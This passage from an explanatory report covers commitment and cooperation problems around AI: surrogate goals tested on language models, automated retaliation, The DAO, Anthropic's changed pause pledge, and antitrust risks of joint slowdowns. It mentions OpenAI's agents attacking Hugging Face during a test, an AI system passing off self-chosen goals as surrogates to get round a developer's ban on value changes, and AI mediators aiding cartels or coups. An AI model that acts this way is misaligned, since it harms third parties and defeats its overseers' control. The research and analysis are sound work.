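The two parliaments leave the decision to expert representatives, Alice and Bob, and don't know what the experts will do. Before the experts decide, the parliaments agree on new instructions. Neither expert may raise an army, but each may still demand the desert by sending only the country's leader. If both leaders turn up, there is no war, and each country gets a payoff of 1. But the experts' contracts penalise them as heavily for this outcome as for a war.

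Alice and Bob therefore face the same payoffs as before, under different labels, and should make the same choices. They will still divide the gains peacefully whenever they would have before, but where they would have started a war, they will now meet in the desert and go home. In the only equilibrium that treats both countries alike, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, so under the old instructions war breaks out one time in 16. The new instructions would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the parliaments don't need to know these probabilities to see that they will not lose by the change.

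Each parliament's instructions take effect only if the other parliament issues matching ones. Without this condition, one country could invade its unarmed neighbour. The penalties must also be real. If Aliceland secretly promised to compensate Alice for the penalty for a clash between the leaders, she could demand the desert without fear, and Bob would have to give way or accept the penalty alone.

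### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats against an AI agent. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a businessman, Bob, whose AI agent negotiates for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob tells his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, at the same cost to her and with the same chance of success.

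Suppose the agent refuses 40% of such demands, Alice always carries out her threats, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost business. The original threat would do him $400 of damage on average, apart from what he loses by giving in. If Alice threatens to burn money instead, that damage falls to zero. Alice loses nothing by the change, so she has less reason to resist it than to resist a vow by Bob never to give in. But the surrogate goal doesn't reduce the harm from threats that succeed, and Bob still leaves the market 60% of the time.

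Alice also has no reason to switch, since the two threats work equally well for her. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests making the agent care slightly more about the surrogate, so that threatening it gives her a small advantage. She would still have to be sure that the agent really cares about burned money. If she suspects a trick, she will go back to the advertisements.

### Tests with language models

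Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can adopt such a goal. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in to each kind of threat. The models didn't make commitments of their own, so the experiment covers only how the victim responds to a threat.

In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat. Others, including strong models, often gave in as readily to pointless threats (such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas) as to real ones. The researchers changed the instructions until the models' responses varied and pointless threats had less effect.

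Explaining surrogate goals to a model and asking it to adopt one worked poorly. A three-step method worked much better. The model first decides whether a message contains a threat to burn money. If so, it rewrites the message as the equivalent ordinary threat. It then answers the rewritten message in a new conversation that omits the original. The last step matters because a model that knows the threat is harmless to its user may be less willing to give in. Additional training on examples, which the researchers tried only on GPT-3.5, worked about as well.

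A surrogate goal should also not change the rest of an agent's behaviour. For example, Bob wouldn't want his agent to campaign against artists who burn banknotes. In 1,216 situations without a threat, the three-step method changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for the additional training.

These results show that the behaviour is achievable in short, artificial scenarios with only two answers. The models, which also included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were several generations old by the time the paper appeared. A real victim might have other options, such as running its own advertisements, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burned money would be. The experiment didn't include a threatener who had to decide whether to trust the surrogate goal.

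### Where the remedy may fail

A party that expects a clash to be harmless may make higher demands. If Aliceland's parliament knows that the worst outcome is an embarrassing meeting in the desert, it may appoint a more aggressive representative. Bobbesia will foresee this and may refuse the arrangement. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore thinks that agents will agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if it doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. Researchers haven't settled how to define that condition, let alone how one side would prove that the condition is met.

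The timing of the surrogate goal may matter for the same reason. If Bob's agent adopts the goal before it makes any demands, it has something to lose by provoking a threat. Alice has good reason to object if the agent instead fixes its demands first, knowing that any damage will fall on the surrogate.

The parties may also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem and imagine a version in which Aliceland takes the desert whenever both leaders turn up. Aliceland would prefer this version, while Bobbesia would prefer the original. They advise accepting whichever version the other side insists on, because in conflicts like this one every good version prevents war. A country that follows this advice avoids the worst outcome but may get the smaller share of the benefit.

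Another approach, which DiGiovanni and colleagues (2024) call renegotiation in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, applies the improvement only after bargaining fails. Suppose A demands half of a resource, and B demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both make the same demands and still fail to agree, but they then resort to a contest without the device. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, the proof that each side would choose such a program assumes that each can verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. This is much harder than checking what a chip has done.

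In the desert dispute, the countries could go unarmed, an option they would normally reject, so a harmless version of the conflict is already available. The game of chicken has no such option, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that most earlier kinds of safe Pareto improvement fail in games like it. They propose selling the risk of a clash to an outside investor.

With the payoffs in the chicken table, both drivers would first bind themselves to swerve on the road whatever they write later, so the cars never collide and the total is always 6 points. Each driver then writes "firm" or "yield" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices together. They divide the points as the table prescribes for the written choices, and the investor gets the rest, which is 6 if both wrote "firm", 1 if only one did, and nothing if neither did. If each driver writes "firm" half the time, the investor can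 expect 2 points. An investor who pays them 2 points in advance raises each driver's average from 2 to 3.

The scheme requires payoffs that the drivers can transfer like money, but security and national survival cannot be transferred this way. The investor profits from quarrels, so it must have no influence over the drivers. The drivers must also make no other commitments before the sale, because they could raise the price by binding themselves to write "firm". In a commitment race, they may already have bound themselves.

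The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to discover these methods for themselves, but it worries that an early, careless commitment could rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid its AI system to change its values without human approval, which would prevent the system from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict had cut it off from its overseers. The group suggests an exception for such emergencies and considers the added risk minimal. But the ban exists to stop an AI system from acquiring goals its developer didn't choose, and a system could try to pass off such goals as surrogates.

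The group also plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. It thinks it may find clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining situations, and it is unsure how much the results will help it understand later systems.

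## Commitments that cannot be undone, and commitments that do not hold

A commitment influences others because its maker cannot easily get out of it, but this also makes a mistaken commitment hard to undo. A driver who has locked the steering wheel cannot swerve for a child who runs into the road. If A and B let a program confiscate a deposit after every alarm, 99 of every 117 confiscations would punish honest sites at the error rates used earlier. They could let an official cancel confiscations, but cheats would also ask for cancellations, so the deposit would deter less cheating.

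### How small risks add up

Suppose a government builds a machine that retaliates automatically when it detects an attack, and each year there is a 1% chance that it goes off by mistake. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one false activation is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. If a rival builds a similar machine, the chance that at least one of the two goes off by mistake in that time is about 63%.

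Keeping the fifty-year risk of one machine to 1% would require a yearly risk of about one in 5,000. Experience could hardly confirm a figure that low, since a machine with a yearly risk of 1% still has a 74% chance of running for thirty years without a mistake.

The machine may still be worth building. If a false activation would do as much harm as the attack, the machine has to lower the yearly chance of an attack by more than one percentage point. A government that can't estimate the chance of a false activation or how much the machine lowers the chance of an attack can't tell whether the machine makes it safer.

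### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate even if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. Accounts differ on how much of the decision to launch it left to people. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), the American nuclear expert Bruce Blair wrote that thousands of warheads could launch automatically if the top commanders were dead or out of action.

In other accounts, officers had a decision to make. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers in a bunker beneath the Urals and sensors to detect the light, shaking and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the leadership was gone, command missiles would take off and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, which would launch even if their own crews were dead. According to The Citizen's opinion article *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge*, the officers had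 to authorise the command missiles, and top officials had to switch the system on beforehand.

These accounts are compatible if "automatically" refers only to the last step, when the nuclear missiles launch in response to the broadcast. In that case, machines gathered the evidence and carried out the order, but people decided whether to give it. The evidence is thin, however. Much of what outsiders know comes from a 2009 Wired article, which IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* traces to an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces.

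WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* recounts that Yarynich and another of Wired's sources said the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. A leader who received a doubtful warning of an attack could wait for better evidence, because retaliation would remain possible even if the warning proved true. This would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, from which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title, a secret doomsday machine fails to deter anyone, but a secret machine can still calm the leaders who know about it. However, the explanation flatters the Soviet military, and outsiders have little means of checking it.

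### The Tornado over Kuwait

People can stop a false trigger only if they have the time and information to question the machine's output. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a US Army crew operating Patriot anti-aircraft missiles in Kuwait had little of either when it shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both men on board.

The inquiry summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Its criteria for identifying these missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado met the criteria as it descended towards its base. It also failed to answer an electronic signal asking it to identify itself, probably because its equipment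 had lost power without alerting the crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification check.

After the Patriot system labelled the Tornado a threat, the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could have overridden the classification by not firing, but they launched the missile. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

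The Patriot crew could not quickly correct the faulty criteria or get a fuller picture of the airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. When FlightGlobal (2004) reports that the Patriot was in "autonomous mode", it means that the crew was isolated in this way, not that the system fired by itself. UPI's *UK Faults Self And US For Plane Shootdown* (2004) reports that Patriots also shot down an American F-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

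### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, a shared digital ledger with its own currency, ether. Such programs, called smart contracts, carry out their terms automatically. The fund's programmers could not change its contract after it launched in 2016. An investor who disagreed with the majority could use an exit function to withdraw a share of the money.

The fund's exit function paid the investor before it updated the investor's balance. Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares it to a cash machine that hands over the money first and deducts it later. Suppose an attacker has 100 ether in the fund and withdraws it with a program that requests another withdrawal as soon as a payment arrives. The balance still shows 100, so the contract pays again, and after twenty payments the attacker has received 2,000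 ether. Updating the balance before paying would have prevented this.

According to lecture slides by Osterrieder (2025), security researchers publicly described a flaw in a smart contract on 9 June, but nobody could patch it. Later that month an attacker took about $60 million in ether. The contract held the stolen ether in a separate fund for several weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave everyone else time to respond.

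They responded by rewriting the ledger. On 20 July, most of the miners, whose computers maintained it, adopted new software that moved about 12 million ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim their money. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85% of miners had joined the new version.

Opponents called this confiscation. Ethereum Classic's *Genesis*, written from their side, says that Ethereum had advertised "unstoppable applications" and disputes the vote that preceded the change. Fortune (2016) reported another complaint, that influential supporters of the reversal had invested in The DAO. Some users kept the old ledger going under the name Ethereum Classic. In September 2016 its currency was worth $119 million in total, and the attacker still held about 5% of it.

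The DAO's code was too rigid for its programmers to repair a known flaw in June, but it did not hold in July, when enough miners wanted a different result. If A and B put their treaty deposits into a smart contract, each would need to know who could rewrite the ledger. If A's allies ran most of the computers that maintain it, A's deposit would not really be at risk.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

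A promise Anthropic made in 2023 failed in the opposite way, because the company could withdraw it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into safety levels and set safeguards for each. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the pledge as also covering model releases. Anthropic wrote the policy and could amend it, so the main thing holding the company to the pledge was its reputation.

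Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, made any duty to delay depend on competitors. The new duties applied to "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. The table compares the two policies for a case where Anthropic has such a model but lacks adequate safeguards.

| Competitors' position | First policy | Version 3.0 |
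|---|---|---|
| Well behind Anthropic | Pause | Delay while the lead lasts |
| Close, and all have strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic matches them |
| Close, and some have weak safeguards | Pause | No duty to delay |

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others go ahead, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may be less safe. The developer that pauses is in the same position as the state that holds back alone and gets 0 in the table for A and B. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and weakened the required safeguards, but thought that would undermine the pledge's intent.

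The first reason supports a conditional promise, but such a promise is useful only if the company can tell when its condition holds. If four competitors each have an independent 70% chance of being able to prove that their safeguards are strong, the chance that all four can is only 24%. Anthropic conceded in the policy that it would often lack the information to know which situation it was in. Better verification would therefore make the promise more useful.

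In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi criticised Anthropic for replacing hard commitments with its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. He also argued that withdrawing the promise openly was more honest than breaking it silently later. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member defended the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". A critic could reply that Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew that his judgement would fail when he heard the Sirens and that he would steer towards them.

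Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July after several revisions, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In the first revision, in April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when it pushed back early training of its next model from that month to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the training delay and that the company would extend it if necessary.

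The delay shows that a developer can hold back without a binding pledge, but rivals can't tell from it what the developer will do next time. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentator's newsletter, objects that only Anthropic knows the original schedule and decides when its safeguards are ready. It accepts that some delay took place, because Anthropic had also disclosed one to investors in a document where a false statement carries legal risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he hopes to formalise such steps over time, though he still considers a general pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

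### What others lose when a promise ends

A party that relied on a promise may have given something up because of it. If A secretly stops holding back, B gets 0 instead of 3. If A tells B in advance, B can race too and gets 1. But even with notice, B can't get back the months it spent holding back or the researchers who left in the meantime.

Several groups may have relied on Anthropic's policy. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted similar frameworks. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on these frameworks. By Anthropic's account, their laws require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. So part of the old policy survives in law, but a duty to publish a plan is weaker than a promise to pause. It is hard to know how much any of these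 groups relied on the promise to pause.

A withdrawn promise also makes the next one less believable. Suppose outsiders think there is a 70% chance that a developer is dependable, and that dependable developers withdraw 10% of their promises while others withdraw 60%. After one withdrawal, outsiders should lower their estimate to 28%. They should lower it less if the reasons for withdrawing would also have persuaded a dependable developer.

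Outsiders may not notice when a developer keeps only part of a promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that AI companies have let in the embedded evaluators they promised but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

### Escape clauses that cost something to use

In 2001 the political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner explained why many trade agreements let a government temporarily suspend its duties if it accepts a penalty. Governments sign such agreements without knowing how much pressure they will later face to break them. Without an option to suspend, a government under extreme pressure would abandon the whole agreement, but governments would use the option constantly if it carried no penalty.

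Suppose A's gain from breaking its promise in a given year is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and that breaking it would end an agreement worth 9 to A. Without an escape clause, A has a 10% chance of breaking the agreement each year, so the agreement has a 35% chance of lasting ten years. With a clause that lets A suspend its duty for a year for a fee of 8, the chance that A complies in a given year falls from 90% to 80%, but the agreement survives because paying 8 is better than losing 9. A fee of 2 would lower the chance of compliance to 20%. If the fee were above 9, A would break the agreement instead of paying.

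This remedy suits tariffs better than AI training. A government can restore a tariff cut after a year, but if A uses the year to train a forbidden model, it will still have the model when the suspension ends. A and B could limit the clause to obligations they can suspend and resume without lasting harm, such as a schedule of inspections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve the risk report if the company justified going ahead largely by the risks that other developers already created. This made the decision to go ahead slightly harder, but it didn't compensate anyone who had relied on the old pledge.

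### Expiry dates

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. If the retaliation machine switches itself off after five years, the risk of a false activation during that time is about 5%, rather than 40%. If a government renews it nine times without looking for faults, the risk over the full 50 years is again about 40%.

The promise loses all its force at the end of the term, and may lose some earlier. In the table for A and B, a state gains 1 point in the last year by racing while the other holds back, and it has no later cooperation to lose. If both expect a race that year whatever happens, neither puts later cooperation at risk by racing the year before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

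A good chance of renewal prevents cheating in the last year of an agreement. Suppose cheating that year gains a state 1 point but rules out renewal, which would be worth 2 points the following year. The state then does better to comply if it thinks the chance of renewal is above one half.

### Renegotiation

If A and B can change their agreement only if both consent, B loses little security, because A still can't leave by itself, but the threat of punishment weakens more. Suppose B cheats for one year and the agreement calls for a year of racing in response. Each state would get 1 that year if they raced, but 3 if A forgave B and they resumed the agreement, so both would gain by agreeing to skip the punishment.

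If B expects to be forgiven, the punishment deters it less. Cheating gains B 1 point and a year of racing loses it 2, so if A forgives with probability *r*, B expects to lose 2(1 − *r*) from the punishment. B therefore expects to gain from cheating overall once *r* is above one half. Requiring consent from a third state might make forgiveness harder, but it would also make it harder to correct a mistaken punishment.

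A rule that lets a majority renegotiate weakens the commitment more, because the minority can lose what the original agreement promised them. In The DAO's case, users who objected to the reversal could only stay on the old ledger.

### Human confirmation

A person who has to approve an automatic response can stop a false one. The table shows how much this helps if the retaliation machine would otherwise have a 1% yearly risk.

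| False alarms that officers stop | Risk per year | Risk over fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 40% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 36% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 22% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 5% |

A crew like the one in Kuwait, with a minute to decide and trained to trust the system, might belong in the second row. To reach the last row, officers would need more time, a source of information independent of the machine, and permission to refuse.

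Officers who can refuse may also refuse a genuine order, which makes the threat less credible. How much this matters depends on what an attacker stands to lose. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 if nobody retaliated and lose 100 if someone did. Attacking is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 1 in 11, or about 9%, so even officers who would refuse 60% of genuine orders would deter it. If the attacker would lose only 10, the threshold would be 50%, and the same officers would not deter the attack.

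Full automation therefore adds least to deterrence when the threatened harm is enormous, which is also when a false activation would be worst. With milder penalties, a government can reserve human judgement for the steps that are hard to reverse. A and B could let an alarm lock a site's chips for a day and require officials from both sides to approve any longer lock.

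## Collusion, exclusion and plots made easier

Wrongdoers also struggle to trust one another, which protects everyone else. A thief can't sue a partner who keeps all the money, and companies that secretly fix prices can't ask a court to enforce their deal. Many harmful schemes therefore collapse or never start. The tools that could help states A and B check each other and keep their promises could do the same for thieves and price-fixers.

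### What holds a cartel together

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, usually by keeping prices high or output low. Each member could earn more by secretly undercutting the others, who can't respond until they notice.

Suppose a member earns *π*<sub>C</sub> in each period while everyone colludes, *π*<sub>D</sub> while it cheats unnoticed, and *π*<sub>N</sub> once the cartel has broken down and everyone competes. The others notice the cheating after *n* periods and never collude again. The member gives next period's profit a weight of *δ* compared with this period's, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. This weight is lower if the member is impatient or expects the cartel to end soon anyway. Cheating earns the member an extra *π*<sub>D</sub> − *π*<sub>C</sub> in each of the first *n* periods but costs it *π*<sub>C</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub> in every later period, so it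 is unprofitable if

*δ*^*n* ≥ (*π*<sub>D</sub> − *π*<sub>C</sub>) / (*π*<sub>D</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub>)

If a member earns 10 when colluding, 18 when cheating and 4 when competing, the right side is 8/14, or about 0.57. To keep the member loyal, *δ* must be at least 0.87 if the others take four periods to notice cheating, but only 0.57 if they take one. A member with a *δ* of 0.8 would therefore cheat if detection took four periods but stay loyal if it took one.

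The same formula applies to a pause in AI training, so faster detection stabilises harmful and helpful agreements alike.

In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that each firm actually charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping that buyers would bargain for better ones. Until then, producers had offered customers individual discounts that rivals couldn't see. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (1997), Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard found that average prices rose by 15–20% within a year. They concluded that other causes, such as a business upturn and a shortage of capacity, explained little of the rise. More probably, prices rose because firms could no longer secretly undercut their rivals. This is a single case, and the conclusion depends on how well the three economists ruled out the other causes.

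*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how container shipping companies signalled future price rises through public announcements. In 2016 the European Commission made them stop publishing non-binding plans, without fining them. The paper also cites a simulation in which pricing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, so distrust doesn't always prevent collusion.

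### Payment for crimes

When someone hires a criminal, whoever acts first risks being cheated. In *The Ring of Gyges* (2016), the computer scientists Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi warned that smart contracts could remove this risk. The contract would hold the money and release it automatically on proof of the crime, so the two sides wouldn't need to trust or even know each other. Their examples include leaking secret documents and stealing cryptographic keys. Similar contracts could also help extortionists.

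Criminal smart contracts are most dangerous for crimes that leave evidence a program can check. For many other crimes, someone would still have to confirm what happened. Juels and his co-authors suggested designing ledgers so that a group of trustees could cancel a criminal contract, but those trustees could cancel lawful contracts too.

### AI auditors and mediators

An AI intermediary could judge much messier evidence than a smart contract can. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, described several such tools in 2026. If one company wanted to prove something to another without sharing its data, the two could jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions. The auditor would examine all of the first company's data and ask for anything that seemed to be missing. It would then give both companies a report that answered the questions, described how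 good its access was and mentioned any attempts to mislead it. Afterward, it would delete the data.

Forethought also describes an AI mediator. Each side would have an AI delegate that learned that side's preferences by reading documents and asking questions. The delegates would talk to the mediator, a neutral system that could receive each side's secrets without passing them on. It would look for deals both sides might accept, and the delegates would take these back to the people they represented. A side could still sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. Forethought thinks people can already experiment with automated negotiation when little is at stake, but that the security needed for high-stakes deals doesn't exist yet.

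Two cement companies could use the mediator to find the price that suited them best and the auditor to confirm every month that neither had offered secret discounts. Deleting the data would protect their trade secrets but also destroy evidence that an investigator might need. Forethought itself warns that confidential tools could help with price setting, crime rings and coup plots.

American courts are already dealing with shared pricing software, a simpler intermediary than an AI mediator. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived claims about such software, emphasising allegations about non-public data and common price recommendations. An AI mediator that used rivals' secrets to suggest a price could lead to similar claims, even if the rivals never spoke.

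People planning a coup have to recruit others, and anyone they approach may report them. If they approach 20 people and each has an independent 5% chance of informing the authorities, the chance that at least one will is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). A confidential matchmaker that found willing partners without exposing anyone would remove much of this risk, and might later help the plotters hold on to power.

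Similar tools could help people resist a coup. Soldiers who would rather refuse an illegal order may obey because each expects to be alone in refusing. A confidential survey could show them how many others feel the same. Forethought notes that tyrants have always tried to limit people's ability to find allies.

The outcome may depend on who gets the tools first. A coup may need only a few well-placed people, while resistance may need thousands. Forethought expects businesses to have stronger reasons than governments or the public to adopt coordination tools, and it warns that tools that are expensive to run may favour the wealthy. The groups that now find it hardest to coordinate, including both dissidents and criminals, could gain the most.

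Forethought still favours developing some versions of these tools. It argues that better coordination may be close to necessary for getting through the development of advanced AI safely, because competition otherwise pushes developers to race. It also expects someone to build the tools anyway, perhaps with less care. That is a good reason to influence their design but a weaker reason to speed up their development, which could also bring harmful versions sooner. Forethought considers some tools hard to misuse, such as openly run group discussions and widely available software that looks for weaknesses in an organisation's rules. Its examples do not include confidential auditors, which would be far more useful for verifying a treaty. It leaves open whether the benefits outweigh the harms.

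### Does better cooperation help on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues propose the broader hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate tend to benefit people overall. They acknowledge that cooperation can harm whoever is left out. Bidders can collude in an auction, criminals can use reputation systems to find reliable partners, and a country that becomes more united can threaten its rivals.

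One argument for the hypothesis is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while any harm to others is a secondary effect, but that harm can be larger than the benefit. In the cartel example, each member gains 6 per period, and customers lose more than the members gain because they pay higher prices and buy less.

Dafoe and colleagues also argue that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out if everyone has them, as when two chess players both train. The gains don't cancel out if only one side improves, so this argument depends on wide access to the tools. They also argue from history that larger cooperative groups, from multicellular organisms to modern states, seem to have done better than smaller parasitic ones. That may be true in the long run and still not protect the people a particular group exploits.

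One proposal is that researchers could favour joint commitments, such as contracts, over unilateral ones. This might reduce threats between the signatories, but a cartel agreement is also a joint commitment, and its victims are usually customers who never signed it.

### When AI companies slow down together

AI development has several features that Idowu and colleagues associate with collusion. A few large companies deal with one another repeatedly, the stakes are high, and newcomers face high costs. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that these companies coordinate the pace of development and asked the American government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day.

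Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic and the three other companies in federal court in California. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers accuse the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they don't object to companies asking the government for AI rules either. To win, they would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and public support for an essay may not amount to one.

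The Sherman Act, the main American law on anticompetitive agreements, bans conspiracies "in restraint of trade". In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) explain that the European Union has a similar ban, which also applies to foreign companies with customers there. European fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. European law exempts some agreements whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefits and the restrictions are indispensable. Hua and Belfield examine 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies and believe that careful design can avoid serious legal problems, though uncertainty about the law could still discourage companies from cooperating.

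The legal risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do.

| Agreement | Possible benefit to the public | Possible harm to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Share reports of attacks and weaknesses in models | Others can fix the same weakness | Small, unless the reports reveal business plans or outsiders can't get them |
| Use the same safety test before release | No company gains by skipping it | The test may favour the companies that wrote it |
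| Pause training or release models on the same date | Everyone has more time for safety work | Customers wait longer, and a safer company can't release sooner |
| Do no more for safety than the law requires | None | Companies stop competing to be safer |

The European Commission has punished an agreement like the one in the last row. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, carmakers that had worked together on technology to reduce emissions agreed not to exceed the legal requirements, and paid about $1 billion in fines.

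An agreement that restricts competition can be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was harmful. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts, one respondent argues that this decision may prevent courts from weighing the safety benefits of an AI slowdown against its harm to competition.

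Other lawyers think a slowdown could be legal. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the end, Clubic reports. He adds that the law allows restrictions that serve a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the companies made their position worse by calling for a slowdown instead of announcing joint work on safety procedures and treating any delay as a consequence.

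Bergmayer's distinction is partly about wording, but it can also change what companies do. Suppose one company could pass a demanding safety test in March and another in June. If they agree only on the test, the first can release its model three months earlier, so it has a reason to make its model safe quickly. If they agree to wait until June, it loses that reason, and its customers wait three months without any benefit. An agreement therefore looks more like a cartel than safety cooperation when it protects the slower company instead of rewarding the safer one.

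This comparison works less well for a pause in training, because a model can do harm before anyone tries to sell it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. A company might also want to pause but not want to do so alone. Suppose a joint pause would delay benefits worth $20 billion, and a disaster would cost $10 trillion. The pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change reliably, and companies that expect a pause to save them money or protect their lead have a reason to exaggerate how much it would lower the risk.

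### What American officials have said

The Justice Department was reviewing its guidance on collaboration between competitors before Amodei's essay came out. In March, Eichelberger (2026) reported in *US DOJ working to make antitrust guidance on collaborations clearer, Assefi says* that Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the department's antitrust division, wanted to make the guidance more predictable. In April Assefi said he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but didn't want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

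Officials were mostly sceptical of Amodei's request for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that this was his personal opinion. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also saw no need for a waiver and said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

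Stanley Woodward, who was leading the antitrust division by September, offered to meet any AI company with a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he alluded to a 2014 government statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical information about attacks. That statement is a good template for sharing reports of weaknesses in AI models. But it doesn't cover agreements about output or strategic plans, so it offers little help to companies that want to pause together.

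### Outsiders

Ferguson suspected that the companies wanted "barriers to entry" that would protect them from new competitors. Safety rules can create such barriers even if nobody intends it. If required tests cost $50 million a year, they take 0.1% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but half of revenue at one with $100 million. Rules can exempt small developers, as the Illinois audit law does, but companies writing their own agreement have less reason to include such an exemption.

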